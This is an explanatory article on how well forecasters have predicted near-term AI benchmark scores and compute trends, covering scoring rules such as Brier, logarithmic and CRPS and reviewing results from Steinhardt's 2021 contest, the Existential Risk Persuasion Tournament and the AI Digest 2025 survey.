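# How well forecasters predict near-term AI capability and compute trends

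## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

Near-term AI forecasting means predicting measurable facts about artificial intelligence, from a few months to about three years ahead. Typical questions are how well the best systems will do on a given test, how much computing power will be used to train them, what they will cost to use and how much companies will spend on them. Forecasts come from surveys, tournaments and prediction markets, from statisticians who extrapolate past trends, and now also from language models. Near-term forecasts are easier to score than predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, because they can be checked against the actual result within a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the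 main weaknesses of long-range forecasting.

### The indicators

Benchmarks are the oldest measure of what AI systems can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a system's score is usually the percentage it solves. Once the best systems score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated and no longer distinguishes between them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, addresses this by estimating a single score for each model from many benchmarks, so harder benchmarks can still distinguish between models after easier ones saturate.

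METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures something else: the length of task a system can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this "time horizon" and put it at around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. The procedure, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes it, begins with people. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. It then runs the AI system six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Since the curve runs on the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes, one can write it as

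P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%; with β = 1 it would be a quarter of h.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the system works alone, which is usually much less. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon also depends on the kind of task, and METR uses mostly software tasks. In a note on the measure's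 limits, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, and error bars of about a factor of two in each direction even for the kind of task it normally uses.

Compute indicators measure the inputs to an AI system. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. Cluster size is the number of chips a developer has connected, and cluster power is the electrical power those chips can draw, in megawatts. Sarma and colleagues consider these inputs comparatively easy to observe, but note that companies keep many of the figures private and that the amount of compute does not determine how capable the resulting model will be.

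Other forecasts cover prices, spending and revenue. Developers usually price access to their models per million tokens, which are fragments of words. The cost per task also depends on how many tokens a model uses, and a model with cheap tokens may use ten times as many to reach an answer. Spending mostly means capital expenditure on data centres and chips. Revenue is often given as an annualised rate, the latest month's revenue times twelve, which for a fast-growing company is well above its actual revenue over the past year.

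Many of these quantities grow by multiplication, so it makes sense to state forecast errors as ratios. A forecaster who expected 10²⁶ FLOP when the actual figure was 2 × 10²⁶ was off by a factor of two, or 0.3 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The absolute error, 10²⁶ FLOP, is hard to interpret.

### The forecasters

People who forecast AI include domain experts, superforecasters and open crowds. Organisers pick domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, without asking for a forecasting record. Superforecasters have earned a forecasting record, mostly on geopolitical questions, but may know little about machine learning. Open crowds are made up of anyone who chooses to forecast on a platform such as Metaculus, which also pays a smaller group of "Pro Forecasters" for their strong results there.

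Organisers usually summarise a group's forecasts by the median, the middle forecast, which a few extreme answers barely affect. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a running test of forecasting ability on questions of all kinds, did this for 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public. A group median is often more accurate than most of the individuals behind it, so comparing one person with a crowd median reflects the effect of averaging as well as differences in skill.

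A forecaster who fits a curve makes no judgment about AI beyond choosing the curve's shape and which data to include. The section on trend lines covers how much those choices matter.

Automated forecasters are language models that produce a probability without human editing. In a typical set-up from Karger and colleagues, a model writes search queries for a news service, filters the articles for relevance and summarises them. A model then reads the summaries, reasons through the question under fixed instructions and gives a probability. Another set-up puts three prompts to each of three models and combines the nine answers. An "AI forecast" can therefore come from a model alone or from a pipeline that adds search and averaging, and the two may differ a good deal in accuracy.

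Any of these forecasters can also produce a nowcast, an estimate of a present value that nobody has published yet. Suppose that on 31 December an analyst uses chip suppliers' monthly sales to estimate what Microsoft spent on data centres in the quarter just ended. This is a nowcast because Microsoft has already spent the money but has not yet reported it. If she also estimates what Microsoft will spend over the next calendar year, that is a forecast. The nowcast can be wrong only because the data are incomplete, whereas the forecast can also be wrong because plans change. Accurate nowcasts are therefore weak evidence that someone can forecast accurately. Questions that open shortly before they close are similar to nowcasts, which is a reason to check how far ahead each forecaster was predicting before comparing their track records.

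### How a question gets an answer

A usable question specifies a quantity, a source, a date and a rule for awkward cases. "Will AI be good at mathematics by 2027?" specifies none of these. "What will be the highest score on benchmark X, on its operator's public leaderboard, at the end of 31 December 2027?" specifies the first three but has no rule for awkward cases. It leaves open whether a score measured by the developer counts, whether the system may use any harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and budget), and what happens if the operator corrects errors in the test. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time horizon measure in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added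 tasks far longer and more open-ended than the original ones. A question about "METR's time horizon", for example, could now have two answers unless it specifies the version.

The wording of a question also affects forecasts. Sarma and colleagues cite the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The medians are 69 years apart, even though the two phrases describe similar events. Wording can also shift near-term forecasts, but by less.

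ForecastBench automates both the writing and the scoring of routine questions. Its software takes a public dataset, fills in a template (will the number of protests in Niger rise by at least 10% over this month's value by a given date?) and asks for a probability at each of eight horizons, from seven days to ten years. When a date arrives, the software takes the answer from the latest version of the dataset. For questions borrowed from prediction markets, Karger and colleagues score each forecast by its squared distance from the market crowd's latest estimate until the question closes. This is a sensible stopgap, but a forecaster who knows better than the crowd gets no credit for it until the outcome is known.

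### Scoring a probability

For a yes/no question, let p be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The two common scores are

Brier score = (p − y)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(the probability given to what happened)

Lower scores are better for both. A forecast of 50% always gets a Brier score of 0.25. An older form of the Brier score adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles the result, so it helps to check which form a study uses. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that the platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

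Why square the gap, when one could simply take its size? Because forecasters respond to the rule. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance, and who pays |p − y|, expects to pay 0.42 if she says 70% and only 0.30 if she says 100%. The rule rewards her for overclaiming. Under the Brier score, a forecaster with true belief q who states p expects to pay

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

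The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the first is zero only when p = q, so she gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, and the logarithmic score has it too.

In a hypothetical example, forecaster A gives a 10% chance that some AI system will pass a certain test by the end of the year, and forecaster B gives 25%.

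| | A (10%) | B (25%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.81 | 0.5625 | 0.2475 |
| Brier, event does not happen | 0.01 | 0.0625 | 0.0525 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 2.303 | 1.386 | ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 |
| Logarithmic, event does not happen | 0.105 | 0.288 | ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18 |

The event happens, and B wins under both rules. Both forecasters thought it unlikely, so a tally of who was on the right side of 50% would rate them equal; *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives that tally as an example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. One event proves little. If A and B kept giving 10% and 25% to a long run of similar events, B would have the better Brier score only if more than 17.5% of them happened. On the logarithmic score, the break-even point is about 16.6%. If 17% of the events happened, A would therefore win on the Brier score and B on the logarithmic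 score, however many events there were. Waghmare and Ziegel note more generally that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The rules differ most at the extremes. If A had said 1%, her Brier score would have risen from 0.81 to 0.98 and her logarithmic score from 2.3 to 4.6, and if she had said 0%, her logarithmic score would have been infinite.

Calibration is a property of a whole record: of all the events to which a forecaster gave 20%, about 20% should happen. If she used the probability p_k on n_k of her N questions, and a share o_k of those events happened, one measure of her miscalibration is

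Σ (n_k / N)(p_k − o_k)²

If 30% of all events happen, a forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely than others. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) therefore describes the aim as forecasts that are as sharp, or concentrated, as calibration allows. Calibration also takes many questions to judge. If ten events each have a true probability of 20%, it would be unremarkable for anywhere from none to four of them to happen. AI questions add to the difficulty because their outcomes tend to be correlated, and one unexpectedly strong model can settle a dozen of them the same way.

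### Scoring a number

A forecast of a quantity is either a single number or a probability distribution over the possible values. Asking for a single "best guess" is ambiguous. Suppose a forecaster thinks next year's longest time horizon is equally likely to be 10, 20 or 90 hours. Her median is 20 hours and her mean is 40. She should report the median if the organisers score by absolute error and the mean if they score by squared error.

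Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that a scoring rule can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. He simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and scored three imaginary forecasters. One knew the process behind the values and always gave the true mean, another always said 5, and the third always said 0.05. By squared error, the informed forecaster did best, scoring 5.07 against 22.73 for the constant 5 and 7.61 for the constant 0.05. By absolute error, the forecaster who always said 0.05 narrowly beat her, 0.96 to 0.97, because she had reported the mean, while expected absolute error is minimized by forecasting the median. The mean and median differ for skewed quantities, and AI indicators that grow by multiplication are often skewed.

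For a full distribution the standard tool is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Write F(x) for the stated probability that the value will be x or less, and y for the value that materialises. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for "will the value be x or less?", added up over every possible x. Gneiting and Raftery give an equivalent form that is easier to compute by hand:

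CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term is the average error, and the second is an allowance for spread that reflects real uncertainty. The score is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so single-number and probabilistic forecasts can be compared on one scale.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark is 40% and the question asks for the best score a year later, which turns out to be 64%. C forecast 55%, so he missed by 9 points and his CRPS is 9. D gave equal chances to 45%, 55% and 65%. Her average miss is 9.67 points and her allowance is 4.44, so her CRPS is 5.22. Her middle value was the same as C's, but she scored better because she also gave some chance to other values. If the answer had been 55%, C would have scored 0 and D 2.22.

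### Why a baseline

Is an error of 9 points good? Nobody can say without knowing how hard the question was. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions confound the skill of the forecaster with the predictability of the thing forecast. Meteorologists deal with this through the skill score, which for any error measure where perfection is zero comes to

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's average error) / (baseline's average error)

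A forecaster's skill score is 1 if the forecast is perfect, 0 if it only equals the baseline, and negative if it is worse. The simplest baseline forecast is that the indicator stays at its latest value. In the example, that forecast is 40%, which is off by 24 points, so C's skill is 1 − 9/24 = 0.625 and D's, using her CRPS, is 1 − 5.22/24 ≈ 0.78.

When an indicator changes slowly, almost any forecast looks good until it is compared with a forecast of no change. Suppose a nearly saturated benchmark rises from 95% to 96% in a year. A forecaster who predicted 94% missed by only 2 points, but a forecast of no change would have missed by 1, so her skill is −1. When an indicator changes quickly, a forecast of no change is easy to beat. If the best score jumps from 40% to 80%, a forecaster who predicted 50% has a skill of 0.25 even though she missed three quarters of the rise.

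Weather forecasters commonly use the historical average for the date as their baseline. Frontier AI has no comparably stable average, because most of its indicators keep moving in one direction. A trend baseline, which assumes that the recent pace continues, is a harder test than a no-change baseline. If the benchmark in the example had been gaining 20 points a year, the trend baseline would have been 60%, which is 4 points off. Against that baseline, C's skill is 1 − 9/4 = −1.25 and D's is about −0.31. Both forecasts do much better than the no-change baseline but worse than the trend baseline, so readers need to know which baseline was used to interpret a skill figure.

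The formula also averages over many questions before dividing, because on a single question where the indicator did not move, the no-change error would be zero and the ratio would be undefined. The skill score is not a proper scoring rule, even when the score inside it is, so forecasters can gain a little by giving answers that differ slightly from what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery, citing earlier work by the meteorologist Allan Murphy, report that for the Brier version this gain fades as the number of independent questions grows.

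## Why did forecasters underestimate benchmark progress between 2021 and 2024?

Forecasters made these predictions between 2021 and 2023, mostly before ChatGPT came out, and the two benchmarks that surprised them most have since saturated. Later forecasts, such as those in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, come from people who could learn from these errors. The early record still matters because much of the common belief that forecasters underestimate AI rests on it, and because it is detailed enough to test explanations for the errors.

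### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. MATH requires a system to write its own answers to problems from mathematics competitions. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The other two benchmarks test vision. Something Something v2 measures video recognition, and a robustness test based on the CIFAR-10 image collection measures how well a system classifies small pictures altered to fool it.

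Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their ranges as well as their best guesses. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool covering all four years, or about $20 per person per question.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

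| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Result minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 robustness | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points |

The results on MATH and MMLU both landed above the crowd's 90% intervals. With four independent questions and well-calibrated intervals, two or more such misses would happen about 5% of the time. But better language models drove both surprises, so the questions weren't independent, and the misses are weaker evidence of poor calibration than that 5% suggests. The crowd underestimated language models in particular, since the vision results came out close to its forecasts and robustness improved more slowly than it expected.

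The crowd's MATH forecast was still better than a forecast of no change. The best score in August 2021 was 6.9%, so the no-change forecast missed by 43.4 points and the crowd missed by 37.6, which gives the crowd a skill score of about 0.13.

The size of the miss was partly due to luck. The 50.3% came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on mathematical text, which Google published on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed. The best score before Minerva was about 7%, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the crowd's 12.7% would have been nearly six points too high. But timing doesn't explain the errors in the crowd's forecasts for later years, which were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Minerva came within two points of the 2025 forecast three years early. The best score in 2023 was 69.6%, and moving the closing date by a day or a month would not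 have made 21% a good forecast for that year.

Steinhardt thought machine-learning researchers would have done worse than the crowd. When he first saw the crowd's forecast of 52% for 2025, he found it startlingly high, and he considered himself more bullish than the typical researcher. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. But he had no registered forecasts from researchers to check, only his own published reaction and some conversations.

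He also got a second opinion from Samotsvety, a well-regarded group of forecasters with an interest in AI, whom he chose for their track record. He paid them around $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. The 50.3% reached in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

### The second year

By June 2023, some forecasters had corrected for underestimating benchmark progress and others had not. The best scores were then 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared these scores with forecasts from several groups and with one that Steinhardt had registered on 17 July 2022.

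His own forecast held up well. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th is his median. The Metaculus crowd gave similar but slightly more bullish distributions on the same date, and he judged that it did slightly better than he had.

The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for the second year running, with the result far outside their distribution. They had less excuse this time because their forecasts closed on 14 August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his. He had warned that their MMLU median, then 72.5%, looked too low, because he estimated that combining two existing techniques would give 74.2%. One participant later asked whether some of the Hypermind forecasts were left over from 2021 and never updated, in which case the second miss would partly repeat the first.

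Sarma and colleagues write that machine-learning researchers had improved their calibration by the contest's second year, while superforecasters went on underestimating progress. The evidence supports the claim about superforecasters better than the claim about researchers, who registered no forecasts in the first year to compare against. Steinhardt points out that he was comparing hallway remarks from one year with formal, lightly paid forecasts from the next, and that the experts who volunteer a forecast may be the ones most likely to be right. The apparent improvement may therefore come from who answered and how carefully. The comparison also covers only two benchmarks, a limit Steinhardt acknowledges for his own success.

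The 69.6% score also depended on the rules. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which reported it, described a method of choosing among a model's answers that added about 10 points, but the higher score did not count because the method used training data that the rules excluded. Weeks after the deadline, another paper reported 84.3% for GPT-4 with a code interpreter, and readers of Steinhardt's post disagreed about whether a system that can run code has solved the problems or only computed the answers. A forecaster who predicted 80% for June 2023 would have missed by about 10 points despite having a fair idea of what the technology could do.

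### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A much larger set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. There were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, although *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a post about the tournament, reverses the numbers. The results below don't depend on which is correct.

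Participants first made their own forecasts, then tried to persuade one another, with rewards for good arguments as well as for accuracy. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three asked about scores on the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with long passages. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

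| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

For a benchmark score, the probability of "the achieved outcome" presumably means the chance of a score at least that high, so a forecaster whose median was exactly right would have given 50%, not 100%. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY would then be close to ideal, and their 25% on MMLU would put the result at their 75th percentile, an ordinary underestimate. The superforecasters' 7.2% would put the MMLU result at about their 93rd percentile, which is a bad miss, though milder than those of the Hypermind crowd in 2022, when the results fell outside the 90% interval.

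On the Olympiad question, the Brier scores were:

Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Both groups did far worse than a 50% forecast, which would have had a Brier score of 0.25. The experts' logarithmic score was 2.45 and the superforecasters' was 3.77. The experts did better under both rules, but this is a single event. Over many similar questions, their 8.6% forecast would get a better Brier score than the superforecasters' forecast only if more than about 5.5% of the events happened.

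The experts were still ahead on all four questions. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* also reports that AI specialists generally expected capability milestones somewhat sooner than other participants did. But as in Steinhardt's contest, the results are not independent of one another.

#### The pooled results

The experts' advantage disappears when all 38 questions are considered together. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

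Individual participants beat neither a no-change baseline nor trend extrapolation. The group's median forecasts were roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change baseline, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

These results are weak evidence about AI, because the pool also includes questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The institute explains that the two baselines did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmark questions fit neither description. The institute's summary gives no separate baseline result for them, but one can be calculated for the Olympiad question. In 2022 no AI had won gold, so a no-change forecast gives the event a probability of zero and gets a Brier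 score of 1, the worst possible. Against that baseline, the experts have a skill of about 0.16 and the superforecasters about 0.05. Both groups narrowly beat "no change", so the pooled finding that individuals failed to beat it doesn't hold for this question.

Trend extrapolation is harder to judge because its forecast depends on where the trend starts. In October 2022, a line through the latest jump on MATH, from 7% to 50% in under a year, would have passed 100% by 2024, while a line through the earlier results would have stayed close to 0%. Neither would have helped a forecaster much, so trend extrapolation's strong pooled results don't show how well it would have done on MATH.

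#### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

One aim of the tournament was to find out whether good short-run forecasters hold distinctive views about existential risk. If they did, their record might help us judge whose long-run estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found only near-zero correlations, none statistically significant, between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various long-term risks.

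This does not show that accuracy is irrelevant. Each person's accuracy score is based on 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so it is very noisy, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. The two camps also disagreed less about the near term. Karger, Rosenberg and their co-authors found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Questions that both sides answer similarly cannot show which side is right. For now, someone's record on benchmarks is not a reason to prefer or dismiss their estimate of extinction risk.

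### Testing the explanations

A general bias towards expecting slow change is unlikely to explain the underestimates, because the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters are known for relying on base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past, which can lead them to expect slow change. They also gave lower probabilities than the experts on all four AI questions. But superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, which were 30 to 60 times the actual amount of 0.01 million.

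A general tendency to underestimate AI progress doesn't explain the misses well. Open Philanthropy's review of forecasts from Metaculus and its AI Progress Tournament cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected *more* progress than occurred. A reply to *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020-2022* used that analysis to argue against reading too much into a few misses on MATH and MMLU. The reply is right that the number of questions was small, but forecasters missed on both benchmarks by a wide margin. The narrower question is why people underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022.

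Forecasters underestimated progress partly because they had little data. A commenter on *AI forecasting one year in* recalled that when the contest opened, the only MATH results came from GPT-2 with extra training and GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt. The researchers who released the benchmark had also warned in 2021 that accuracy rose only slowly with model size, and that substantial progress would probably need new algorithms. A forecaster who trusted their paper would have ended up near the crowd's forecast of 12.7%. But while a lack of data justifies wide intervals, it doesn't by itself explain why the central forecasts were too low.

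The best-supported explanation is that forecasters did not allow enough for new methods and larger models arriving together. Some of the early XPT forecasts were made before Minerva, while the final ones came after it. Steinhardt reports that superforecasters' first-stage forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, barely above what Minerva had just achieved. The experts' early forecasts were higher, though Steinhardt notes that they may simply have heard about Minerva in time. At least one participant cited Steinhardt's first-year results as a warning not to underestimate future progress.

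Steinhardt's second-year forecast shows the mechanism in more detail, because he had published his reasoning beforehand. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH: better ways of combining many sampled answers, more training on mathematical text, prompts that draw out better step-by-step reasoning, a better-trained model and a larger one. He could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points, on the assumption that only some of these would happen. The gain was 18 points by his count, which he later split up roughly as follows:

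| Source of improvement on MATH, 2022–2023 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Training on the model's own correct step-by-step solutions | +8 points |
| GPT-4 larger than Minerva | +5 points |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | +4 points |
| More training data overall | +2 points |
| Less specialised mathematical training than Minerva | −1 point |

These are one person's guesses after the fact, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or training data. But they show how a forecaster can underestimate progress by considering each improvement separately, finding each one small and uncertain, and leaving some out of the total. Steinhardt left out the extra training data that tends to come with larger models. He also hadn't considered that a new model could be worse than its predecessor in some respect, which pushed him toward overestimating progress. On MMLU, the gain came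 mainly from scale, since GPT-4 set the record with five worked examples in its prompt and no special training for the test.

Other XPT answers suggest that forecasters expected little growth in scale. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of training spending with Epoch AI's estimates. Superforecasters' answers implied growth of 6.4% to 11% a year and experts' answers 5.7% to 19.5%, against Epoch AI's 34% to 91.4%. Over two years, spending would grow by a factor of about 1.2 at the superforecasters' highest rate and 1.8 to 3.7 at Epoch AI's rates. This evidence is indirect, since Epoch AI's range was itself an estimate, meant for a model of long-run AI progress, and the experts included people from outside AI. Low spending forecasts also can't explain why experts did better than superforecasters on the benchmarks, because the experts' spending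 forecasts were almost as low.

Forecasters' intervals were too narrow, which made their errors look worse. The intervals were narrow partly because Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter on some questions. In a comment on *AI forecasting one year in*, Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose predictions Steinhardt had discussed, estimated a 40% chance that wider limits would have brought the first MMLU result inside his 90% interval. For MATH, he thought it about 90% likely that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile. Progress also outpaced the forecast from Samotsvety, which used a different tool without such limits.

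The XPT forecasters erred more by setting their medians too low than by making their intervals too narrow. Steinhardt noted that the experts' ranges were narrower than the superforecasters', yet the experts looked better because their medians were higher. He had no 2024 results yet, so he compared the forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's from August 2023, which gave a 50% chance that MMLU scores would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that they would pass the experts'. If the institute's later probabilities are the chances of a score at least as high as the actual one, the actual score passed neither 95th percentile, so both groups' ranges were wide enough to include it.

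Low pay is a weaker explanation. Twenty dollars a question doesn't pay for much research, but Samotsvety was paid a high hourly rate and its forecasts were also too low. Access to information may have mattered more. A participant in both Hypermind and the XPT commented on Steinhardt's second post that they had stayed out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's score many months before the public did. People inside or close to the leading companies already knew some results that outsiders, however skilled, could not have learned from public data.

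## Have forecasters done better on benchmarks since 2025?

By the end of 2024, forecasters could allow for the misses on MATH and MMLU, and some apparently did. In a large survey about 2025, the median forecast was close to the result on most benchmarks, and the scenario *AI 2027* predicted more progress on one of them than occurred. But when a panel of experts forecast a coding benchmark for 2026, a new model scored above their median forecast within weeks.

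### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that publishes explainers and demos about AI, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) counts 421 respondents after filtering, who could skip any question. Most came through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they already followed the subject. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

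Forecasters answered five questions, each about the best score on a different benchmark by 31 December 2025. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and an expert's reference solution gets 1. A system that beats the expert's solution scores above 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from software projects, Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld has everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems.

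| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.23 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |

The scores and forecasts are Epoch AI's, and the skill figures come from applying the skill formula to the other three columns. Adding up the errors on the four benchmarks with percentage scores before dividing gives a skill of about 0.67, compared with 0.13 for the Hypermind crowd's first forecast on MATH. Results were above the median forecast on four of the five benchmarks, though only barely on RE-Bench and FrontierMath. On the four percentage benchmarks, the average result was about 6.5 points above the forecast, so forecasters still underestimated the results slightly.

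The skill figures depend on the starting scores. The starting score of 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified was OpenAI's figure for o3, a model it had announced but not yet released. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it, because they understood it to be the best of five attempts and the question allowed only one. If the starting score is instead the earlier record of 55%, the respondents' skill rises from 0.23 to 0.73. On Cybench, the organisers told respondents that the best score was 35%, not knowing that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Using 45% as the starting score lowers the skill from 0.57 to 0.46.

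The FrontierMath forecast also looks better than it was. Answers given before OpenAI announced o3 were too low and later ones were slightly too high, so the combined median of 40% was accurate partly because these errors cancelled out.

### Why the survey missed on Cybench and SWE-bench

Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations respondents wrote and found two likely reasons for the low Cybench forecasts. Some respondents argued that the benchmark was hard but did not extrapolate from its past scores. Many also expected that AI companies would not publish good results, though the companies did. These respondents reasoned that a high score on a hacking test suggests that a model could help with real attacks and invites scrutiny.

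The outdated starting score probably contributed too. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding 27 points to the correct starting score of 45% gives 72%, which would have halved the miss from 20 points to 10. This assumes respondents thought in terms of gains, but some may have had a final score in mind.

Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which stopped near 81%. Some had argued that its coding tasks suited the new reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that companies train their models to do well on it, or that benchmarks tend to saturate quickly once scores start to climb. Epoch AI thinks these arguments were broadly right and can't fully explain why scores didn't go higher. One clue is that all the models Epoch AI had run on the benchmark had together solved 87% of the problems, and the median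 respondent expected a single system to solve slightly more than that.

The reasons varied on the other benchmarks. People with low forecasts for OSWorld thought it required vision, which language models are bad at, but a system can do many of the tasks without looking at the screen. The result of 72.6% was about the same as the 72.4% that computer science students scored when the benchmark's creators tested them. On RE-Bench, some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, the average of the estimated ceilings for the seven problems, and Epoch AI suspects they never checked for a ceiling.

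Even people who follow AI professionally overestimated progress. A writer at Epoch AI expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The test's difficulty levels turned out to be a poor guide to which problems AI systems could solve, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. A high score had seemed likely because about a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a system that could do graduate mathematics might be expected to solve most of them.

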